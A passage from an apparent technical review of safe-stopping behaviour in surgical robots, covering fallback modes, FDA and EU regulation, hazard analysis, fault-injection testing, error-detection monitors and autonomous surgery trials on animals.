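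Another rule says that an interruption to the power supply, or the return of power, must not cause a loss of basic safety or essential performance. In the da Vinci 5 dispute, this means the robot must behave safely when the supply fails, even if faulty wall wiring caused the failure. A long reboot breaks the rule only if it creates a physical hazard or removes a function that counts as essential performance. A manufacturer that does not list keeping the camera picture as essential performance has more room to argue that losing it is acceptable.

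### Fallback in machines that control the body

Like surgical robots, some earlier medical machines can endanger a patient by giving up control. They include ventilators, drug pumps and insulin pumps that measure the patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves. According to *FDA issues draft guidance on assessing physiologic closed-loop control devices* (Eglovitch, 2022), these devices have a sensor that measures something in the patient's body, a controller that determines the response, and an actuator that delivers the treatment.

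If an automated insulin pump loses its glucose reading, it can't reliably adjust the dose, but giving no insulin could also become dangerous. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for such controllers, therefore includes the concept of a *fallback mode*, a defined way of operating that the equipment enters when automatic control can't continue. For example, the pump might deliver a constant dose until the sensor recovers or a person takes over.

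For example, when Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump lacks reliable sensor data in automatic mode, it can deliver a fixed background dose for up to 90 minutes. If the problem persists, the pump switches to manual mode and follows a preprogrammed dose schedule. The patient continues to receive insulin throughout, and neither fallback depends on a correct glucose reading.

The FDA adopted the same approach in its 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The guidance treats fallback as part of the design and also covers the operator who has to take over. Someone who has watched an automatic system work well for hours may trust it too much or lose track of what it is doing. When automatic control ends, the operator therefore needs to know the patient's condition and the machine's last action, as well as the fact that control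 has ended.

Neither document was written for a robot like the da Vinci, which controls the position of a tool. A closed-loop controller regulates something in the body, such as glucose. The fallback model is still more useful than checking only whether the machine has stopped, because the manufacturer has to say what treatment the patient will receive between the end of automatic control and the start of human control.

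For the half-closed clip, a safe stop might mean keeping pressure on the artery. This is harder than giving a fixed dose of insulin, because the right pressure depends on where the jaws are and how fragile the vessel is, while glucose usually changes slowly enough for a modest dose to be safe for a while.

Automation may also lengthen the wait for help. FDA slides from MHSRS, a US military medical research conference, suggest that closed-loop ventilation could let each caregiver manage more patients during a pandemic, but a caregiver with more patients will take longer to reach any one of them. If autonomous surgical robots let one surgeon supervise several operating rooms, each robot's fallback would have to last longer too.

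### The FDA's draft guidance for surgical robots

The draft guidance *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices – Premarket Submissions*, listed in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) on 24 September 2026, sets out what evidence manufacturers should provide when they apply to sell a surgical robot. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, describes it as apparently the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, more than 30 years after ROBODOC's first operation.

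The draft runs to 50 pages. According to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, its topics include system stability and latency, instrument motion and position control, visualisation, software, wireless technology, clinical data, labelling and training. Several of these affect stopping directly:

- *Latency* is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's. If it grows too long, the surgeon is correcting errors that have already changed, so the robot may need to slow down or stop.
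- *Stability* means that the arm settles where the surgeon puts it instead of oscillating. An unstable arm could be dangerous even if every sensor is working.
- *Position control* determines how far an instrument may stray before the robot treats the difference as a fault.
- *Visualisation* matters because a surgeon who loses the picture cannot safely finish closing a clip, even if the arm still obeys.

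Clinical data might also show how often surgeons convert. Innolitics' *Hominis Surgical System*, a summary of the evidence for a robot used in hysterectomy, lists conversion rate as an outcome in a review of published studies. But conversions caused by machine faults are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure.

Monitoring after sale can fill part of that gap, and the FDA sometimes requires such evidence. Innolitics' *K231798* reproduces a regulation for surgical robots built into an operating table. The regulation requires clinical testing before sale, or a combination of such testing and surveillance after sale. Surveillance would be more useful for judging stops if it recorded every stop and what the surgeon was doing at the time, as well as injuries.

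### What the draft leaves out

The draft covers teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous systems and remote teleoperation, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. According to Medmarc, the draft defines remote teleoperation as using a console outside the operating room where the patient is, so even a surgeon in the next room would be outside its scope.

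This is a sensible boundary for a stop, because a surgeon in the room can walk to the table and help. A remote surgeon can't, and a lost connection can cut off both their commands to the robot and their advice. SRS (2026), the programme of a Society of Robotic Surgery panel on telesurgery, lists "fail-safe transition" among the questions to resolve, along with latency and connectivity. It also includes the question of which problems belong to the device and which to the hospital or network. A lost connection may belong to both the device and the hospital, because the robot has to hold the tissue and the hospital has to provide someone able to operate.

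The exclusion of autonomous systems leaves a more basic gap. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the FDA's general description of robotic surgery, describes the surgeon as using software to control and move the instruments. The TSolution One fits this description poorly because it mills bone from a stored plan while the surgeon holds a button, and a machine that chose its own cuts would fit it even less well. The TSolution One also seems to fall outside the new draft, because nobody teleoperates it.

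Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, has nonetheless announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical systems, including robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. If one of these robots stopped midway through a blocked artery in the brain, it would raise the same problem as the half-closed clip, but no one could press on the vessel by hand.

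The FDA has begun to describe degrees of independence in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, though the paper proposes no policy changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises the scale, which runs from providing information, through supervised action, to fully autonomous action. Such a scale could help decide how much evidence to require, but it would not identify the moments when stopping is dangerous. For example, a supervised robot closing a clip may need a better fallback than a fully autonomous one taking a photograph.

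### The comments and the December workshop

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups wanted the draft to have narrower cybersecurity requirements and align more closely with other FDA guidance. They also wanted answers to questions about animal testing and simulation. The simulation questions are the most relevant to safe stops, because manufacturers cannot ethically test a stop on a bleeding patient. The FDA's view of simulators and animal tests will therefore affect how they prove that a fallback works.

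In a letter dated 23 November, AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, asked for the guidance to be more "risk based" and "less prescriptive" (Struck, 2026, *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*). The Medical Device Manufacturers Association made a similar request and also asked for clearer expectations on cybersecurity and training (*Medical Device Manufacturers Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*).

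AdvaMed's position has some merit for stops. A rule that every arm must brake within 10 milliseconds of any fault would be easy to enforce but could require the robot to leave a clip half closed. A risk-based rule would let the manufacturer design the robot to finish closing the clip when that was safer. But the manufacturer would also choose the assumptions behind the design. A manufacturer that assumed help would always arrive in 30 seconds could justify a fallback that fails after a minute.

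Guidance could avoid both problems by specifying what manufacturers must analyze without dictating how their devices must respond. The FDA might require every manufacturer to identify the worst moments to stop, explain the fallback for each, and measure how long takeover takes. A bone mill and a clip applier could then behave differently, but reviewers could still compare the manufacturers' reasoning.

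A public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 covered autonomous and remotely operated robotic devices. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to help it understand the benefits and risks. The planned topics were terminology, technical considerations and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

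Fallback and takeover belong under those technical considerations, but the workshop was held to gather views and set no requirements for either. The guidance on teleoperated robots is closer to completion. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

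### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act does not define "safe state", so it is unclear whether a robot that brakes while an artery is bleeding complies. The Act's aim of protecting health suggests that the patient must be safe too. Article 14 also leaves room for a short delay, because it requires a procedure that leads to a safe halt but does not require all motion to stop at once.

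Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers a person's decision to stop the robot but does not specify when the robot should stop itself. Article 15 comes closer to covering automatic interlocks, because it mentions backup or fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. Neither article sets a time limit for a human takeover.

These duties would apply to a surgical robot only if it contained AI that made it "high-risk" under the Act. A medical device generally qualifies if the AI is the device itself or a safety component, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale. A learned system that chooses where to cut would count as AI under the Act, but a conventional interlock that compares two sensor readings under fixed rules probably would not.

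The original Act applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would shift medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. If that became law, Article 14 would affect surgical robots mainly through later changes to medical device rules.

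The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to surgical robots, whether or not they use AI. For devices with programmable electronics, it requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks and loss of performance that follow a single fault. This general duty is stronger than a requirement for a stop button, but it too leaves the design of the stop to the manufacturer.

### A sample stop requirement

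The following requirement is for a robot with several arms, one of which is applying a clip. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Sample wording | What the manufacturer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two position sensors on an idle arm differ by more than 2 mm at the instrument tip for three checks in a row, 1 millisecond apart | How large and how long a disagreement has to be |
| Surgical state | A clip applier on another arm is partly closed, and that arm passes all its own checks | Which moments need special treatment and how the robot recognises them |
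| Response | Brake the idle arm, let the clip close, then brake the other arms without loosening their grip and alert the whole team | Whether to finish, hold, retreat or stop at once |
| Time limit | Stop the idle arm within 10 milliseconds and the clip applier within 2 seconds, then maintain every grip for 5 minutes without mains power | How long each step may take and how slow a handover to allow for |
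| Evidence | No failures in 300 tests with deliberately introduced faults, and successful takeover within 5 minutes by teams that did not help design the robot | How many tests to run, in what conditions, and what counts as success |

The standards affect every row of the table but don't set the numbers. IEC 60601-1 requires protection after a single sensor fault, and ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to consider what harm the resulting stop could cause. Neither sets 2 mm as an acceptable error. If the idle arm's tip were moving at 100 mm a second, it could travel another 0.3 mm during the three checks and 1 mm while stopping, so it could end up 3.3 mm from where it should be. That might be harmless in open space but serious beside a bile duct.

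The surgical state uses only what the robot can measure. The robot can detect that a clip applier's jaws are partly closed, but it may not be able to detect whether an artery is between them. The sample requirement therefore treats every partly closed clip as dangerous to interrupt. As a result, the clip applier stops slightly later when the clip is on nothing important, but the robot doesn't have to recognise an artery through blood.

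Three hundred tests without a failure would show, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tests resemble real faults. A manufacturer could reasonably want stronger evidence for a common fault, or accept less for a very rare one. The rules require evidence that the protection works, but the manufacturer and the regulator reviewing its application decide how much is enough.

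The five-minute grip is more than twice as long as the 130-second handover in the earlier example, so it allows for a slow team. But the manufacturer does not control how many trained people a hospital puts in the room, so it would have to state the necessary staffing in the robot's instructions and test whether ordinary teams could complete the handover within five minutes. If they regularly took six minutes, the grip would have to last longer, or the robot would need another way to control the bleeding.

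## How is stopping behaviour tested before use on patients?

Engineers first list the stops that could hurt someone. They then cause faults on purpose, in a simulator or on a robot with no patient attached, and measure what the machine does. If they leave a stop off the list, such as one that occurs while a clip is half closed, nobody will test it.

### Looking for dangerous stops on paper

The commonest method in radiotherapy is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found in 48 of 62 studies. The analysts list the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. They score each failure for how often it occurs (O), how severe its effects are (S) and how hard it is to detect (D), and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

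RPN = O × S × D

Failures above a chosen cut-off need a remedy, typically one that makes them rarer or easier to detect.

Suppose engineers score the failure of a position sensor in the arm that closes the clip, rating each factor from 1 to 10. They give it 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and, because an interlock catches nearly every such failure, 1 for detection. Multiplying the scores gives 24 out of a possible 1,000, which will probably fall below the cut-off. But the same interlock that lowers the score also leaves the clip half closed. A false stop may not appear in the analysis because it can happen when no part has failed. For example, two working sensors might briefly disagree by slightly more than the limit during a fast movement.

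Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can show when stopping is dangerous if the analysts work through the steps of the operation instead of the robot's parts. In *Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Laparoscopic Colon Surgery Training*, surgeons, an anaesthetist and nurses scored each step of a keyhole colon operation on pigs. A similar team could enter "robot stops" as a possible failure at every step, and would surely score it higher when a clip is half closed than when a grasper is empty. The scores still depend on judgement. When ten experts scored the probability of hazards for a new surgical robot in *Safety Issues in the Development of an Innovative Medical Parallel Robot*, their scores for one hazard ranged from 10 to 45.

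System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from commands instead of failures. The analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then ask when each command would be dangerous. For the command to brake, the gallbladder operation gives these answers:

- *Not given:* a sensor fails and the arm keeps moving.
- *Given in the wrong state:* the arms brake while the clip is half closed.
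- *Given at the wrong time:* the arms brake after one has already torn the vessel.
- *Given for the wrong duration:* the brakes release before anyone has control of the artery.
- *Given but not carried out:* a worn brake slips.

A surgical robot's arms can stop while a clip is half closed, brake too late or release too early even when every component works as designed. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and a related method to study a robot that holds up patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*). Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed actions and people misreading the robot's state, not from component failures.

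In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the RAVEN II, an open-source teleoperated research robot. Their list of unsafe commands includes braking when nobody has pressed stop and the software has not triggered one. They link this false stop to the hazard that the robot becomes unavailable during the operation. However, the conditions they list are states of the robot, such as whether the surgeon's foot pedal is down, and don't include what the instruments are holding. A false stop with empty jaws would therefore be the same entry as one with a half-closed clip.

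### Causing faults on purpose

The next stage is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults and watch the result. Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues wrote software that corrupted chosen values in the RAVEN II's control program while the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement. They injected 2,146 faults across 45 scenarios. Most had no visible effect or crashed the system before it logged the outcome. The team ran the revealing scenarios 368 times in all and recorded those results by hand.

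In 23 scenarios, the fault corrupted the surgeon's commands or the robot's calculations. Six of these caused unwanted movement, a collision or broken cables. Nine triggered an emergency stop, four left the robot stuck, three had no effect and one is unaccounted for. The paper counts the nine emergency stops as successes and describes the four cases where the robot got stuck as having no potential for harm. That is reasonable for a robot on a bench, but if the jaws had been closing on an artery, any of these stops or stuck cases could have been dangerous.

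The tests also showed that the robot did not match its original design, which required the safety processor to monitor the motors and brakes. The processor in the tested robot received no feedback from them, so it could command the brakes to engage but could not check that they had held.

A fault's effect depended on what the robot was doing. Corrupted motor commands had no effect while the arms moved to their starting positions, but once the robot was ready for surgery, they made the arms jump and broke cables. A false speed reading drove an instrument into the floor of the work area during start-up but had no effect later.

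In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) found that timing mattered just as much when a simulated RAVEN II robot picked up a block and put it down. Of the 651 faults they injected into the gripper's position and opening angle, 498 (76%) made the robot drop the block or fail to release it. Small errors in the opening angle caused 2 failures in 72 injections during one part of the movement, but 94 in 96 when they covered a later and longer part, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to either case.

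Engineers also need to test faults that develop slowly. The general robot simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) can introduce motor, sensor and gripper faults suddenly or gradually. Gradual faults are harder for an interlock with a fixed limit to detect, because the arm may drift for some time before a reading crosses that limit.

Each test should record how quickly the robot detected the fault, how far the instrument moved before stopping, and the final state of the robot and tissue. If the tip is moving at speed v, the robot takes time t to detect the fault and apply the brakes, and the brakes then slow the tip at a rate a, the stopping distance is

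d = vt + v²/(2a)

A tip moving at 100 mm a second, with a 50-millisecond delay and braking at 2,000 mm/s², travels 5 mm before the brakes act and 2.5 mm afterwards. A fault that speeds up the motor during the delay would increase the stopping distance. The test should also record the final state, including whether the clip is closed, how hard the jaws are gripping and how long that grip lasts.

### Why a pass on an idle robot says little

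The table pairs some steps of the gallbladder operation with three faults. Each cell shows what the robot and team would have to achieve to pass.

| What the robot is doing | Position sensors disagree in the working arm | Camera picture fails | Mains power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with empty jaws | The arm brakes | The arms hold still | The arms brake |
| Holding up the gallbladder | The arm brakes without tearing tissue, and staff can open the jaws by hand | The grip holds until staff can see the jaws and open them | The grip holds until staff can open the jaws by hand |
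| Sealing a small vessel | Motion and current both stop, and staff can seal the vessel another way | The current stops, and staff restore a view before blood hides the vessel | Staff have another way to seal the vessel |
| Closing a clip on a nicked artery | The arm brakes, the jaws keep their pressure, and someone controls the artery in time | The jaws keep their pressure until the team can see the artery | Battery power keeps the jaws pressed until someone controls the artery |

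Almost any robot with working brakes will pass the test in the top row. The jaws are empty, so engineers won't notice a grip that fades after a minute, and nobody has to take over. Even the braking result may not apply to the bottom row, since the RAVEN II tests showed that a fault can be harmless in one phase and violent in another.

Adding the results together can hide this. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 tests, 990 while idle and 10 with a half-closed clip. From the total, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. But if we count only the ten clip tests, we can conclude only that it fails less than 26% of the time with a half-closed clip. Each box in the table therefore needs its own tests. At 300 per box, that would be 3,600 tests, even without varying how far the clip has closed.

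### How many uneventful operations are enough?

The same statistics apply to operations on patients. If each operation has a probability p of a harmful event, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, a manufacturer would need about 6,000 operations without a harmful event, or about 9,500 with one. The calculation assumes that the operations are alike, so a software update that changes how the robot stops could make earlier operations poor evidence.

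Clinical trials are far too small for this. In the Tokyo series of 544 chest operations, no robot problem led to a complication during surgery, which puts the rate below about 1 in 180. That series took roughly ten years, so at that pace the hospital would need more than a century to reach 6,000 operations. Sixty hospitals could reach that number by doing 100 operations each, but this would expose 6,000 patients to the risk the trial was meant to rule out.

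Even 6,000 operations would barely test the fallback. If the robot stopped in 1% of them, and 2% of those stops came at a dangerous moment, there would be 60 stops and about one dangerous one. If that patient came through unharmed, the fallback's true failure rate could still be 95%.

It is more efficient to measure P₁ (the chance of a stop at a dangerous moment) and P₂ (the chance that such a stop causes harm) separately, then multiply them.

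Logs can help estimate P₁. Intuitive's database for the X and Xi covered about 5,000 operations a day in 2022, so it would reach 6,000 in just over a day. If the logs record jaw positions, engineers could count the stops that happened with a clip applier partly closed. They could also run a new interlock's software on the recorded data and count its false stops without affecting any patient. But logs from one robot may not apply to a new design, and they don't show what happened to the patient.

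Simulation and animal work can help estimate P₂, the fallback's failure rate. In a living animal, the artery bleeds and a team has to control it. If teams succeeded in 30 such tests without a failure, the fallback's failure rate would be below about 10%. If logs also showed that fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations had a stop at a dangerous moment, the risk of harm would be below 1 in 10,000. Confidence in that combined figure would be at least 90%, slightly lower than for each part, because either could be wrong. This would be stronger evidence than 6,000 uneventful operations, provided that the animals' arteries and the teams resembled those in ordinary hospitals. Simulation can supply thousands more tests, but their value depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

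### How well do simulated operations match real ones?

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulator with the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a version of the da Vinci that researchers can program. The simulator is a video-generating model trained on recordings of the robot. It generates the next 12 frames from the current image and the next 12 planned movements. The program controlling the robot uses the last frame to plan the next movements, and the cycle repeats.

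Six control programs attempted four needle and suturing tasks on a practice pad, ten times each, on the real robot and in the simulator. The simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.72 when people judged the simulated videos and at 0.76 when software did. At 0.72, the simulated rates account for about half of the variation in the real ones. The simulator overstated success by 14 to 15 percentage points, and it sometimes showed a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper. When Zbinden and colleagues trained it without examples of failure, it overstated success by 32.5 points.

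They also tested three gallbladder tasks on pig organs outside the body: placing the first clip, placing the third, and cutting the cystic duct. The control program succeeded in 7 of 9 real attempts and 8 of 9 simulated ones. This is encouraging, but with only nine attempts, the success rate on the real robot could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Simulated results from a faster successor, *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026), had a correlation of 0.70 with real results on four tasks, so agreement with the real robot does not seem to have improved.

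**The reported tests of Cosmos-Surg-dVRK include no machine faults or stops.** They measure only whether the robot completed its task. Some faults, such as conflicting readings from joint sensors, would be hard to add because the simulator works from images and planned movements and has no such sensors. Engineers could simulate a stop by freezing the movements and letting the video continue, but the simulator's gallbladder training used organs with no blood flowing through them, so it has little basis for predicting how a nicked artery bleeds. The gallbladder recordings also contain no failures, and leaving out failures made the practice-pad version's predictions so optimistic. The simulator is useful for choosing which control program to try on a real robot, but it can't yet show that a stop is safe.

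### Monitors that detect unsafe surgical actions

The da Vinci's fault checks look for problems in the machine. Researchers are also developing monitors that track the surgery and raise an alarm when a robot that is working properly does something unsafe. If such an alarm triggered a stop, the monitor would need the same testing as any other interlock.

Yasar and Alemzadeh built a monitor that identifies the surgeon's gesture from the instruments' motion, then looks for errors typical of that gesture. During practice suturing on a dVRK, with the correct gesture supplied, it flagged 76% of unsafe movement samples but also 27% of safe ones. When it had to identify the gesture itself, its alarms came an average of 57 milliseconds after the error in suturing and 1.7 seconds after it in the simulated block task. It gave advance warning of 44% of the suturing errors and 28% of the block errors.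 A late alarm can't prevent the first tear, though it may still stop the robot from pulling on a caught needle.

*Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a newer monitor that combines video with written descriptions of gestures and errors. The monitor examines two seconds of surgery at a time and processes each window in about 36 milliseconds. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops with missed errors and false alarms, was 0.76 on practice tasks and 0.75 on video of real prostate operations.

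The score for real surgery makes the monitor look better than it is. The monitor classified 62% of those windows correctly, which, combined with the score, implies that about 55% of all windows contained errors it caught and only about 7% were normal windows it left alone. Unless nearly every window contained an error, it must have raised many false alarms. Many of the errors are also technical slips, such as an instrument going out of view, that would rarely justify a stop. The monitor may be useful for training surgeons, but it is far from ready to stop a robot during surgery.

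In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had much better results with programs that control the robot themselves. Their monitor learns from successful runs what the camera image should look like shortly after each set of commands, and raises an alarm when the actual image differs too much. They set the alarm threshold at the largest difference in 19 successful runs, so the monitor needs no examples of failure.

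The failure detector was tested on two simulated tasks and two tasks on a real da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) surgical robot with artificial tissue. Using a camera near the instrument's tip, it detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%), on average 0.98 seconds after they began. It raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera farther away, it detected only 46.2% of the failures, which matters because a surgical camera may not be able to stay close to every instrument.

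The delay would matter more for some dangers than for others. In the average delay of 0.98 seconds, an artery bleeding at 100 mL a minute loses less than 2 mL, but an instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels almost a centimetre. The delay also varied widely. The monitor detected simulated blood on the lens in 0.07 seconds but took 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position.

Even a 2.5% false-alarm rate per task may be too high for a whole operation. Zbinden and colleagues used recordings of gallbladder surgery divided into 17 tasks. If each task had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of operations would have at least one. The rate per task is also uncertain, since it averaged 4.7% when the team trained the monitor four times from different random starting points.

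The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, and the other 90 were the control programs' own mistakes. The monitor caught 98.7% of the deliberate failures but only 87.8% of the programs' own mistakes, so it missed those mistakes about nine times as often. This suggests that testing a monitor only on deliberately caused failures, known as fault injection, can make it look better than it is.

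Detecting a failure is useful only if the robot can then do something better than carry on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this with simulated robots that handle household objects. They saved the simulation at many points in each run, then compared different responses from the same point. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which carrying on would have worked at least half the time. When the robot could also pause, let go and back away, the number rose to 34.

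They also calculated when stopping and restarting the task is worthwhile. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before needless restarts outweighed its benefit. The real monitors did better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was no better than ignoring them in any of the 15 comparisons of net benefit.

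Those percentages don't transfer to surgery. Missing a failure can do far more harm in an operation than in a household task, which would justify more false alarms, but nobody can restart a task after cutting an artery. The same method could still be used to test surgical robots. A simulator could start two runs from the same saved moment, with a clip half closed, then brake the arm in one run, finish closing the clip in the other, and compare the blood loss. This would show what would have happened to the same patient if the robot had kept going, which MAUDE cannot show, but only if the simulated artery bled like a real one.

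## What have experiments with autonomous surgical robots shown about stopping?

Several research teams have let robots choose their own movements during surgery on animals, and one company has started to do so in people. These teams wanted to know whether a robot could do the work, so they describe finished operations in much more detail than interrupted ones. The few stops they report show when a stop is likely to happen and who has to deal with it.

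### Four live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a program to remove a rabbit's appendix. A surgeon performed or rehearsed the operation many times on four live rabbits, using ordinary keyhole instruments fitted with motion sensors. The program, which researchers call a policy, learned to imitate 849 recordings of the surgeon's work. It uses the camera image and the instruments' positions to generate the next movements for two general-purpose robot arms. One arm lifts the appendix with a grasper, and the other closes its jaws on the tissue and cuts it with electric current.

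The team then used the policy on four other rabbits in one day. Each time, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared their starting positions with the recordings, and handed over control. During the operation, the surgeon pressed a key to signal the start of each new phase and could take back control at any time.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
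| Time cutting with current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest entry-point error | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |
| Starting measurements within the recorded range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not given |
| Who finished the operation | Policy | Policy | Policy | Surgeon, by hand |

The interlock that enforces the joints' limits stopped the fourth operation, aborting the handover before the policy could act. A robot arm can often hold an instrument's tip in the same place with its joints bent in different ways, and the left arm had started in an awkward arrangement. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

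This was a good moment to stop, because the policy had not yet moved anything. If the arm had been allowed to start, it might have reached its limit with the appendix half cut. Checking the joints before the handover would have been better, because the surgeon could then have repositioned the arm and run the policy.

A stricter check can also cause false stops. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six starting measurements were outside the range in the recordings. An interlock that required all six to be within range would have blocked both operations.

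The entry-point error measures how far an instrument's shaft drifts from the point where it passes through the abdominal wall. Too much drift pulls on the wall, so the abort threshold was 5 mm. Under the policy's control the error never exceeded 0.84 mm, so the experiment did not test how well this interlock stops the robot. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering the robot. If the same limit still applies after a surgeon takes over, it could stop the robot while the surgeon is trying to rescue the patient.

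Cutting had its own interlocks. The current came on only if the policy's request was strong enough, the policy made two requests in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator allowed it. The jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken during cutting, but closed jaws could be holding the wrong tissue, and none of the other automatic conditions directly checks for that.

Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues tested the policy on recordings it had not seen. They would have accepted up to 5% false firings and 30% missed firings, and the actual rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. Tolerating more missed firings than false ones makes sense before a cut begins, when a missed firing causes only a short delay, but partway through a cut a missed firing could leave a vessel partly sealed.

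The most important result for stopping may be that the program meant to recognise the surgical phase failed. Its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time in the live rabbits. In earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it had typically jumped ahead to the final phase, the cut, within about 11 seconds. The surgeon therefore had to press the keys. A robot that can't distinguish lifting from cutting also can't identify when a stop would be dangerous, so it could not safely choose between braking at once and finishing its current action.

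### What four animals can show

The study shows that a learned policy can complete this operation in a live animal, and that an interlock can return control to a surgeon before the robot touches tissue. It provides very little evidence of how often either would happen. Three of the four attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The policy controlled the robot for only 66 seconds in total, and no interlock halted the robot while it was holding or cutting anything.

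The team's simulations also show that counting safety violations alone can be misleading. They compared 31 designs, ending a run if the entry-point error exceeded 10 mm. The design they chose exceeded this limit in 3 of 16 runs and completed the approach to the appendix in the other 13. A large general-purpose model for medical robots exceeded it in 2 of 16 runs but never closed the jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues point out that a policy that does nothing never exceeds the limit. A record of few injuries likewise means little unless it also shows how much surgery the robot did.

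### Eight gallbladders outside the body

*SRT-H*, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, describes a system that used a da Vinci surgical robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal. The system put three clips on the cystic artery and three on the cystic duct, then cut each one between its clips. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders from dead pigs without anyone correcting its movements.

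The robot can try to correct errors instead of stopping. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, one program checks recent camera images every three seconds, chooses the next step and determines whether the robot needs to correct itself. If it does, the program issues an instruction in ordinary words, such as "move right arm to the right", and a second program turns this into about two seconds of movement. The first program correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed after a wrong correction because it could check new images and try again.

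Axel Krieger, who led the research, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had anticipated likely mistakes. They started some training runs with the clip applier or cutter misaligned so that the robot would learn to recover. If the applier missed the artery, for example, the robot would detect the miss and try again.

Trying again works only if the mistake is reversible, as when an applier misses the artery. A robot can't undo cutting the wrong tube, an error that appeared among the simulated failures when Zbinden and colleagues later tested a variant of the program. The first program's three-second cycle is also slow for catching fast errors, since an instrument moving at 10 mm a second could travel 3 cm between checks.

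People still had to load each clip and swap the clip applier for the cutter, and the robot paused automatically while they did. These stopping points were chosen in advance and came between steps, when the applier was not squeezing anything, whereas a sudden fault could stop the robot at any point.

A supervising surgeon could stop the robot and finish manually, and people could also correct it with verbal commands in ordinary language. Krieger's team ran it slowly to leave time to intervene, and it took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon. Nobody had to intervene in the eight operations, so the experiment did not test a takeover. Eight successes are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

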